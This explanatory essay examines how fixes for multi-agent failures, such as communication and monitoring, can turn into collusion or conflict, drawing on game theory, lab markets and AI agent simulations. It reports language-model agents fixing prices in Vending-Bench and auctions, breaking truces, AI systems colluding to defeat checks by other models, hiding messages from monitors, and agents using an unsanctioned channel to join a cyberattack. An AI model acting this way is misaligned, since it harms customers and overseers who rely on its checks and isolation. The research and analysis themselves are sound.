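# How fixing one type of multi-agent failure can create another

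## Kinds of multi-agent failure, and what it means for a remedy to move one

A multi-agent failure is an outcome that several agents produce together and that is worse, for them or for others, than another they could have reached. The agents may be people, firms, states or AI systems. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's or systems' choices, describes a handful of standard failures, and economists, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed remedies for each. Most of these remedies give the agents a new ability: to talk, watch one another, punish, commit in advance, or sign enforceable contracts. The agents keep that ability after the original problem is gone. A displaced failure is one that arises, or starts to matter, because a remedy for a different failure worked.

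### Four kinds of failure

Miscoordination occurs when agents that want the same outcome miss it because their actions do not fit together. Drivers can avoid head-on crashes by all keeping left or all keeping right, but not if some keep left and others keep right. The usual simple model is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each a payoff of 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, but it gives each hunter less. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better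 choice only if *p* is above 3/4. If each hunter puts that probability at 70 per cent, both will hunt hare and get 3 instead of 4.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment that produced miscoordination between language models. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, so the result illustrates how two habits that work locally can fail together, but not how often this happens on real roads.

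In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate gains 2 by defecting, so confidence in the other player, which is all the stag hunters need, does not help here.

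| One player's payoff | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (to cooperate is to hunt stag) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a broader definition of a social dilemma. Besides some conditions that make mutual cooperation attractive, it requires either "greed" (what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator) or "fear" (what a player loses by cooperating against a defector). Greed is −1 and fear is 3 in the stag hunt above, and greed is 2 and fear is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so both games qualify. The narrower definition, which separates the two games, is more useful for studying remedies because reassurance can overcome fear but does nothing about greed.

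Language models face social dilemmas too. Hammond and colleagues describe the GovSim benchmark, in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 models manage a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

In a distributional dispute, all the agents prefer some agreement to none, but they disagree about which one. Suppose two agents can divide 100 units and each names a demand at the same moment. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing. Every division that uses up the 100 units is an equilibrium. At 50–50 or 90–10, for example, an agent that raises its demand by one unit gets nothing. Neither agent gains by cheating on a division that both expect, so this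 is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is not a stag hunt either, because the two agents rank the possible divisions in opposite orders. If each agent thinks it is due 60 and demands that much, both get nothing. When a distributional dispute ends in delay, no agreement or a damaging fight, the result is a bargaining breakdown.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms someone outside the group. If the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two sellers, and "cooperate" means keeping the price high, then moving from payoffs of 1 each to 3 each benefits the sellers but harms buyers, who do not appear in the two-player payoff table. According to *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of an introductory course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. Telling them apart requires knowing who is harmed and whether anyone had good reason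 to want the agents to compete.

Hammond and colleagues use three failure modes rather than the four listed above. They sort cases by how far the agents' objectives overlap and by whether the people concerned want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination and collusion have roughly the same meanings as here. Cheating and disputes over terms both fall under "conflict", which covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting (one where interests partly agree and partly clash) that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would be better for one agent and worse for none. Mutual defection counts because 3 each is better than 1 each, and incompatible demands count because any division is better than nothing. They acknowledge that others use "conflict" more narrowly.

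The broad label "conflict" suits a survey of risks but is less suited to tracing what a remedy does. A contract may stop two agents from cheating and leave them fighting over its terms, and both problems are labelled conflict. The report's definition of miscoordination is rather strict by contrast. It requires identical preferences over outcomes, although the report also allows for settings with substantial common interest. The stag hunt is one of these settings, because a player who hunts stag alone fares differently from one who hunts hare.

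The same authors expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They think conflict and collusion may get worse as capability grows, because these failures come from the agents' goals. Such a shift would count as displacement only if the ability that fixed the miscoordination also led to the later failure.

### A test for displacement

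A displaced failure meets three conditions. First, the remedy reduced the original failure. Second, the new failure works through the ability or agreement that the remedy supplied. Third, without the remedy, the new failure would not have occurred or would not have mattered.

Suppose two farms draw on the same underground water, and each pumps too much, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They sign a contract that sets quotas and fines, and the over-pumping stops. When the contract comes up for renewal, they spend a year in court over the size of the quotas. This case meets all three conditions: pumping fell, the lawsuit is about the terms of the contract, and the size of a quota was not worth a lawsuit while nobody could enforce it.

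The verdict would be different if the story changed slightly. If the farms had bypassed the meters and pumped as before, the remedy would not have worked. If the meters had been expensive but the farms had agreed on quotas, the remedy would have been costly, and the farms could have weighed the expense against the water saved. If the farms had fallen out over a shared road, they would have quarreled with or without the contract.

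The counterfactual condition is the hardest to check. An experimenter can run the same game with and without a given ability and compare the results. Researchers can seldom make that comparison when they study the history of a market or an arms treaty, so claims of displacement based on that history deserve less confidence.

A remedy that moves a failure can still be worth having. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 1 without a contract. With an enforceable contract each gets 3, unless talks over the terms break down, which happens with probability *q* and leaves each with a lower payoff *d*. The contract raises the expected payoff if 3(1 − *q*) + *dq* > 1, that is, if *q* < 2/(3 − *d*). If a breakdown only returns the agents to mutual defection, then *d* = 1, and the contract raises the expected payoff unless breakdown is certain. If a breakdown means a fight that leaves each agent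 at −3, the contract does so only when the chance of a fight is below one third. This calculation excludes losses to outsiders, which need to be counted separately.

### Why a new option can leave everyone worse off

Giving agents in a group an extra ability can hurt them. It can't hurt a lone decision-maker, apart from the effort of thinking about it, because someone choosing alone can ignore a new option, so their best choice is at least as good as before.

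When a player in a game gains an option, the other players respond to its existence. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could only cooperate, and got 3 each. If both are then given the option to defect, the equilibrium payoff falls to 1 each. Either could decline to defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with less.

An option can even harm the only agent that has it. For example, suppose the owner of some goods can either keep them or hand them to a seller. If the owner keeps them, each gets 1. If the owner hands them over and the seller can only share the proceeds, each gets 3. If the seller can also run off with everything, doing so would give the seller 5 and the owner 0. An owner who foresees this keeps the goods, and each gets 1. The extra option therefore reduces the seller's payoff from 3 to 1, even though the seller never gets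 to use it. This assumes that the seller cares only about its own payoff and that the owner knows it.

The seller would benefit from giving up the option of running off, if it could prove that it had done so. But the ability to give up options visibly is itself a new option, and it also affects how others behave. Clifton points out that in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, this ability gives both drivers an incentive to throw out their steering wheels.

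### Three routes from one failure to another

The most direct way for a remedy to create another failure is to give agents an ability that can also be used for harm. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give several examples in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The ability to make believable commitments makes both promises and threats more credible. Knowing what another agent wants helps in finding a deal that suits that agent, but it also reveals where the agent is vulnerable. An agent that learns to send messages others take to be honest has learned much of what it needs to deceive them.

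A remedy can also expose an existing disagreement. Two agents who expect each other to break any agreement have little reason to argue over its terms. Once agreements are binding, the difference between a 60–40 and a 40–60 division is worth 20 units to each agent, and either may be willing to give up part of that to fight for the better share. This conflict can arise without anyone misusing the ability to make binding agreements.

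In other cases, the agents solve their own problem but the solution harms others. Dafoe and colleagues mention the cryptocurrencies, hidden marketplaces and reputation systems that let criminals trust one another, and the danger that greater cohesion within one country can pose to its rivals. Sellers who manage to keep a price high are another example. This route is the least likely to correct itself, because nothing has gone wrong by the agents' own measure and the people harmed may have no say.

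A single remedy can open more than one of these routes to failure. Agents that can punish each other can use that power to sustain honest cooperation, extort payments from a weaker member of the group, or keep a cartel together. The right remedy therefore depends on which route led to a particular failure. Limiting threats does not help two sides that cannot agree on terms, and helping sellers bargain may hurt buyers if the sellers are negotiating how to divide a market.

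### Earlier statements of the problem

Economics has a related general result. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1973, first published in 1956), Lipsey and Lancaster argued that when one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is not in general the best policy. Lancaster gave an example, quoted by Gradoz in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (2025), of an economy with one competitive sector, one monopoly that nobody can change and one regulated monopoly. The regulator should generally set a price above marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), even though pricing at marginal cost would be right if every sector could do so.

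Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, shows that the theorem extends well beyond economics but that some constraints require no surprising adjustment. The theorem is about maximising a single objective, but agents in a game pursue several, so it applies to them only by analogy. It implies that repairing one defect among several need not help, but gives no reason to think that such repairs usually do harm.

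Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can help agents cooperate, have named this problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes of "back-fire risks" and of "dual-use" capabilities, a term borrowed from goods with both civilian and military uses. Its examples are commitment, sanctioning and theory of mind, which is the ability to reason about what others think and feel. In its course, the foundation recommends developing early what promotes safety and delaying what adds to risk, but it acknowledges that nobody yet has a clear account of what this would mean for cooperative AI.

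In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues divided the possible harms of improving cooperation into three groups. First, cooperation can harm those outside the cooperating group, as in collusion. Second, getting better at cooperation can also make agents better at coercion. Third, much cooperation depends on coercion and competition, as when the parties to a contract submit to punishment for breach. These groups cover misuse and harm to outsiders, but not the exposure of a dispute that was previously not worth having.

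They also offer the opposing hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to be good on balance. Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, and larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better in the long run than smaller parasitic ones. Gains in coercive skill should roughly cancel if everyone makes them, much as chess lessons for both players leave the balance between them unchanged. They grant that this last argument works best where coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another. For destructive abilities, they appeal to deterrence and cite the restraint of nuclear powers.

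The weak point is the comparison with chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so equal improvement leaves both where they were. In Chicken both drivers can lose, and if they are equally able to commit to driving straight, they may crash instead of cancelling out each other's advantage.

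## Communication: from miscoordination to collusion against outsiders

A simple remedy for miscoordination is to let the agents talk. In the stag hunt, two hunters who each see a 70 per cent chance that the other will choose stag both hunt hare, because stag is worth the risk only above 75 per cent. If one says "I'm going for the stag" and this raises the other's estimate to 80 per cent, the listener expects 3.2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts stag. If the speaker foresees this, both hunt stag and each gets 4. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't change the payoffs or commit anyone to an action.

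In the driving experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, the agents could not do this. The two models, trained on different countries' driving rules, each chose a move based on a vision model's description of the road. Neither could tell the other which side it would take, and they usually blocked the emergency vehicle.

### From an announcement to a joint plan

When agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. Hammond and colleagues point out that the leader then has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. But the followers have to understand the announcement as the leader meant it. If both driving models had announced that they would "yield as the rules require", they would have agreed and still steered to opposite sides. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a problem of grounding, which means connecting words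 to the same actions.

The listeners also have to believe the announcement. A hunter who says "stag" and is believed gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by switching to hare, so the speaker has a reason to follow through. Slightly different payoffs would make the message less trustworthy. Suppose hunting hare paid 3.5 when the partner hunted stag, because there would be less competition for the hares. A hunter who had already decided on hare, perhaps because they doubted the partner, would want the partner to choose stag. That hunter would say "stag" whatever they planned to do, so the partner would learn less from hearing it.

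In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, talking should not change what players believe or do. A player who plans to defect gets 5 if the other cooperates and 1 if not, while a player who plans to cooperate gets 3 or 0. Both therefore want the other to expect cooperation and will say "I'll cooperate", so the listener learns nothing about what they will do. Even a listener who believed the promise would gain by defecting, because that yields 5 instead of 3.

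This reasoning assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, but people seem to be more cooperative than that. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) cites experiments going back to the 1970s in which non-binding talk made people more cooperative in social dilemmas.

Players have more uses for communication when a game is repeated. A player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, and if that loss is large enough, steady cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Constant defection is still an equilibrium too, and there may be many others, such as taking turns to get the better payoff. Choosing among them is a coordination problem, which the players can solve by talking. Talking is also useful after someone deviates. The others must decide whether the deviation was a mistake, a misunderstanding or the end of cooperation, and an apology or an offer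 of compensation may persuade them to keep cooperating.

Economists disagree about how much difference communication should make. As Fonseca and Normann explain, unenforceable talk doesn't change players' incentives, so the standard theory of repeated markets often predicts the same set of equilibria with and without it. Talk can, however, change which equilibrium the players reach. Some theorists have argued that it should weaken cooperation, because players who can talk their way back to friendly terms risk less by cheating. Fonseca and Normann report that earlier experiments gave this argument little support.

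Sellers can use the same steps to form a cartel. One seller names a high price, the others believe it will charge that price, and they charge it too. This solves the sellers' coordination problem at the buyers' expense.

### Laboratory markets with and without chat

Competition law treats talk between rivals about prices as a serious offence, and evidence of it often decides a case. The effect of such talk in real markets is hard to measure because the records cover only cartels that were caught and prosecuted. Fonseca and Normann avoided this problem by running laboratory markets in which they could allow or prevent communication.

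In the experiment, 168 students each played a firm in a market with two, four, six or eight sellers. In every period, each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. Production cost nothing, and each of 300 simulated buyers wanted one unit and would pay up to 100 for it. The firm with the lowest price served all the buyers, and firms that tied shared them. If everyone else charged 100, a firm could take the whole market by charging 99. In a single round, the only equilibrium prices are 0 and 1.

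In the main sessions, the students played 29 periods without communicating and then 24 periods in which they could exchange anonymous typed messages for one minute before choosing prices. Nothing enforced their agreements. The table shows the average sale price, excluding the first five periods.

| Number of sellers | Price without chat | Price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
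| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

The price rose in all 24 markets. Chat had the largest effect in markets with four sellers. Pairs of sellers had already kept prices fairly high without chat, and in larger groups chat often failed to keep prices high. Groups of eight sellers who could chat charged only slightly more than pairs who could not.

The simulated buyers always bought, so the sellers' gain equaled the buyers' loss. With four sellers, the price rise of 75.3 on 300 units cost buyers about 22,600 in experimental money per period. In most real markets, some buyers would stop buying at the higher price, causing an additional loss that doesn't benefit the sellers.

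Practice does not explain the result. In six four-seller markets that had no chat in either phase, the average price was 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second. Fonseca and Normann also ran another six markets with chat in the first phase only. The price there averaged 89.0 in the first phase and 67.0 in the second, compared with 6.0 in the markets where sellers had not yet talked. The students had agreed on a plan, and many could follow it without further messages.

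The transcripts show that 14 of the 24 markets in the main sessions reached a common price of 100 in the first period with chat. In five markets, the sellers took turns charging 99 and serving all the buyers while the others charged 100. This requires each seller to know whose turn it is, which would be hard to arrange without communicating. None of the sellers who adopted this arrangement broke it.

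Chat also helped sellers preserve agreements after someone cheated. In one two-seller market, a student apologised for undercutting their partner and offered to charge 100 in the next period while the partner charged 99. The partner accepted. In 19 cases across all the markets, a seller broke a common price of 100 by charging 99, and in 8 of them the sellers prevented any further fall in the next period. But talk did not always work, and one group of eight held the price at 100 for twelve periods before one seller undercut the rest. Over the next few periods, the group exchanged threats, apologies and new promises while others began to undercut as well. Then the agreement collapsed, and the price averaged 38.4 for the remaining seven periods.

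The eight-seller markets are hard to explain if talk only helps players choose among equilibria. Each phase had at least 20 periods. From the twenty-first on, play had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each period, so a seller at that stage could expect about six more periods, counting the current one. A seller who undercut the other seven would earn almost as much at once as in eight periods of equal sharing. Undercutting was therefore more profitable at that stage than keeping to the agreement, even if the price then fell to zero for good, and a seller who expected the agreement to collapse after period 20 had less reason to keep to it earlier. Yet the price in these markets averaged 55.2 with chat. It drifted down over the phase, so some students may have come round to this reasoning, but promises seem to have influenced others more than the theory allows.

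Later work makes it harder to predict from these results where real cartels will form. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared groups of two, four and six firms that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, again with and without written chat. They argue that when firms can already keep prices high without communicating, they have less to gain from an illegal agreement. Firms may therefore talk less in markets where collusion is easy than in markets where it is hard.

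Students played all of these firms in a simplified market. In the 2012 experiment, the firms had identical costs and saw every price after each period, so they could detect any cheating. Real sellers often have different costs and can't see all of their rivals' prices. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends on conditions that real markets may not meet.

### Language-model sellers

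In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with language models. They put five buyers and five sellers, all using GPT-4.1, into a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. They prompted every agent to secure the greatest possible profit for its firm, without suggesting collusion. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers, and in another ten it could not.

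The average trade price was 90.52 with messages (95 per cent confidence interval 88.06 to 92.87) and 87.71 without them (86.18 to 89.69). The intervals overlap, so the evidence that buyers paid more is weak. The evidence that the sellers tried to collude is stronger. With messages, they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their written reasoning, as rated by a second model, contained significantly more attempts to coordinate.

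Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, however, any price from 80 to 100 would clear this market. An average slightly above 90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and the comparison between the two conditions is more informative.

The sellers do not seem to have profited from talking. Their total profit was 450.60 with messages and 612.82 without, although these estimates are also very uncertain. This is probably because sellers who held out for higher prices made fewer sales. Each missed trade wastes the 20 units that a buyer and a seller could have divided, so an unsuccessful cartel can hurt its own members as well as its customers.

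The forum report *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes smaller auctions, with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. All the models in those auctions used the message channel to agree on minimum prices.

More recent models have had longer to form and break agreements in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, using e-mail, internet search and tools for stocking and pricing. Its score is its final bank balance. According to slides from a talk at AI Engineer (2026), the designers create incentives to misbehave without prompting the agent to do so. However, the prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. Futurism reports that in the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

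In an Arena run described by Claude World, an unofficial website, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The cartel included models from three companies. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, some of that difference could be chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. Andon Labs found that this was only part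 of the explanation, because the share of e-mails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

Some of the agreements were short-lived. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. If customers go to the cheapest machine, Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to take its rivals' sales. This shows the weakness of cheap talk in a social dilemma, since Sol benefited both from the others believing its promise and from breaking it.

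According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed splitting up products or setting minimum prices.

These simulations show what agents do with a communication channel, but they are less useful for measuring its effect, because all the agents had e-mail and there was no group without it whose prices could serve as a comparison. Every agent in the double auctions and in Vending-Bench also had instructions to make as much money as possible, and agents with a broader goal might behave differently.

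Vending-Bench resembles displacement in one respect, in that the agents had e-mail for ordinary business, such as negotiating with suppliers, and also used it to organise cartels. A full test would give a group of agents a channel to solve a coordination problem, confirm that it worked, and then check whether the same group used the channel against outsiders, but none of these experiments did all three.

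### When the outsiders are the people in charge

Collusion can harm the agents' own principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act, as well as customers. Hammond and colleagues note that several proposals for making AI safe rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. For example, one model may check another's work or look for its flaws. If the two models collude, the check no longer works, and the people relying on it may not realise.

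Such collusion could be more stable than a price cartel, where each member is tempted to undercut the others, as Sol did. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems may also collude because they share a goal that their developers did not intend. In that case, none of the agents gains by breaking the agreement. As in the stag hunt, cheap talk is enough, and nobody needs to enforce the agreement. We therefore can't rely on distrust between AI systems to limit this kind of collusion.

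In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Nobody had opened this channel to fix another problem, so the incident was not a displaced failure. It does show how many agents can join a collective effort once they can communicate, although the numbers alone do not establish how many would have attacked without the board.

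### Closing or watching the channel

One way to prevent collusion is to restrict which agents can communicate. Competition law forbids rival firms from discussing prices but leaves each firm's employees free to coordinate with one another. Operators of AI agents could similarly allow messages within a team and block them between competitors. This works less well when the same agents must cooperate on some matters and compete on others. Delivery robots from two rival companies need to agree on who goes first at a junction, but customers would not want them to agree on which company serves which street.

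Another possibility is to restrict what agents can say. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) compared two kinds of communication in laboratory markets. Hard information, which usually means information others can verify, raised prices only slightly, but soft information raised them substantially. That suggests letting sellers exchange verifiable facts but not discuss their plans.

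Agents often need to share their plans to avoid miscoordination. A hunter who knows there is a stag in the forest still doesn't know whether the other hunter will go after it. A driver needs to know which way the other car is about to move. A filter that blocked every statement of intention would stop a seller from proposing a price, but it would also block the messages most useful to hunters and drivers.

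Closing a communication channel after agents have agreed on a plan may do little to undo the plan, at least where they can still see one another's prices. In the four-seller markets where Fonseca and Normann switched off the chat after the first phase, prices stayed far above those in markets that had not yet had chat.

Watching the channel preserves more of its benefits, because honest drivers lose little if a third party can read their messages. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in their metals market. They warned the sellers that a regulator was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone who colluded. A separate model rated the messages, and if it found strong signs of collusion, all the sellers' later messages were limited to five characters. The average trade price fell from 90.52 to 86.24.

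The effect disappeared in further sessions where the prompt included a message from the chief executive saying that the agent would be decommissioned if it did not maintain healthy profit margins. Prices averaged 96.26 without monitoring and 96.16 with it. The threats existed only in the prompt, so this does not show how agents would respond to penalties that someone actually imposed. It does suggest that a warning is not enough when another instruction pushes the agent more strongly the other way. Monitoring also depends on the watcher understanding the messages, and Hammond and colleagues describe evidence that language models can sometimes hide one message inside another.

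In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for going beyond warnings. They propose that operators specify what each agent may do and what others can observe, then monitor the group as it runs and reward or penalise its behaviour. They want the group monitored because agents that behave well when tested alone may still learn to collude when they interact. The paper does not test this framework.

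The market experiments give little evidence of what people lose when communication is restricted, because the sellers' messages mainly served to raise prices and buyers lost nothing when sellers were silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters who can't communicate may get 3 each instead of 4. Agents that can't communicate can rely on conventions fixed in advance, such as which side of the road to drive on. Hammond and colleagues recommend these where communication is impossible or insufficient. But a convention works only if all the agents have the same one, and the two driving models had different ones.

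## Monitoring and punishment: from free riding to cartels and retaliation

Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on players being able to see who defected and punish them. Larger groups use the same remedy against free riding, in which members enjoy a shared benefit but leave others to provide it. Villages, for example, inspect fishing catches and fine anyone who takes too much. But cartels also need monitoring to detect members who undercut the others, and people who can punish free riders can also use that power against other people.

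### The detection lag

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone. Suppose both players cooperate at first, and both defect for good once a defection is detected. If detection takes *k* rounds, the defector gains 2 in each of those rounds and loses 2 in every later one, compared with continued cooperation. Let *d* be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit received a round later. The gain is then worth 2(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) and the loss is worth 2*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*), so defecting brings no net gain if *d*ᵏ is at least 1/2.

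Suppose two firms share a monopoly profit *M* equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes almost all of *M* until its rival notices, and then a permanent price war reduces both firms' profits to zero. The cheat gains *M*/2 in each of the first *k* periods and loses *M*/2 in every later one, so the condition is again that *d*ᵏ is at least 1/2. With *n* firms, a cheat gains more and loses less, so *d*ᵏ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*.

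| Periods before cheating comes to light | Lowest discount factor, two firms | Lowest discount factor, four firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The threshold of one half in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the payoffs, but in both games a shorter lag lets less patient players cooperate. If the discount factor is 0.7, cutting the lag from three periods to one makes cooperation an equilibrium for two villagers who share a fishery with these payoffs, and for two firms that share a monopoly. The same arithmetic applies to states that monitor each other's weapons.

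Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. The calculation also assumes that players never mistake bad luck for cheating. In the 1980s, the economists Green and Porter analysed firms that can't see their rivals' output, only a market price that also moves with demand. A cartel of such firms has to start occasional price wars even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise cheats could always blame weak demand. Better monitoring lets the cartel avoid these price wars, so buyers lose the lower prices they would have paid during them.

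### Publishing the price of concrete

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to publish list prices but give individual customers confidential discounts, often of a quarter or more. In October 1993, the Danish Competition Council decided to publish the prices that individual plants had actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped that builders would use the figures to shop around and so push prices down.

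Instead, average prices for the two grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*). The paper looks most closely at four plants that together served most of the market around Aarhus. The Council released its first figures on 8 April 1994 and the next on 5 July, and between April and July these plants' prices jumped by 20 to 25 per cent. Early on, prices differed from the average by up to 30 per cent, but by the end of the period they were within 2 to 4 per cent of it and the largest discounts had gone.

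Before publication, a plant could offer one builder a discount without its rivals finding out. Once the figures were published, rivals could expect to see the discount in them after about three months. That is still a long lag, but a firm that discounts the future by 2 per cent a quarter would meet the two-firm condition even if cheating took eight years to discover. If firms were that patient, the fact that rivals would find out at all probably mattered most.

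Albaek and his co-authors considered other explanations for the price rise. Shortages were unlikely to explain it. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete output rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41 per cent of their production capacity and 62 per cent of their delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper.

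The regional pattern also fits their account. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the Council published figures for only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants already faced little local competition. However, Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the Council published nothing, so they could rule out several rival explanations but could not directly measure what would have happened without publication.

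The Council stopped publishing the figures in December 1996. It noted that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. The firms could hardly have produced such reliable figures themselves, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to misreport them to a trade association. The Council would probably also have objected to firms exchanging prices.

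Limiting access to data on rivals' prices can weaken competition when only some sellers lose it. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a retail fuel market in which one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, and price competition weakened. They argue that losing the data committed the company to its own prices. A seller who can't respond quickly to a price change is more predictable, so rivals may find it safer to keep their own prices high.

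### Pricing software at German fuel stations

Software that automatically sets fuel prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. A public transparency scheme already reported stations' prices, so a program could track nearby competitors' prices continuously and respond at once. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted it.

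The size of the effect is less certain. Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising a then-forthcoming paper they co-wrote, put the average increase at about 15 per cent. They reported margins almost 40 per cent higher in small markets where every station had adopted the software than in those where none had. In announcing a talk by Ershov, the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gave 30 per cent for the small markets. An earlier draft of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) reported 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent in two-station markets. All three sources agree on the direction of the effect.

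The main difficulty is that nobody outside the industry could see which stations used the software. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting their products. That timing supports the method, but some of these stations may have changed how they set prices without buying software.

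Stations also choose whether to adopt the software. An owner might adopt it because local demand is growing, which could itself raise margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that head offices help pay for new technology. This works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin through the software alone. If a head office introduced the software and a new pricing policy together, the estimate would combine their effects.

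The software's apparent effect on margins was much weaker at stations without competitors. This fits poorly with the explanation that the software, if it raised margins at all, did so by helping stations judge what drivers would pay, since stations without competitors could have used that help too. Clark and Ershov report that in markets where all the stations adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Such a response leaves a cheat little time to profit, as the detection-lag condition requires. However, stations that were simply matching each other's low prices would respond the same way, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of an illegal agreement.

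### High prices without messages

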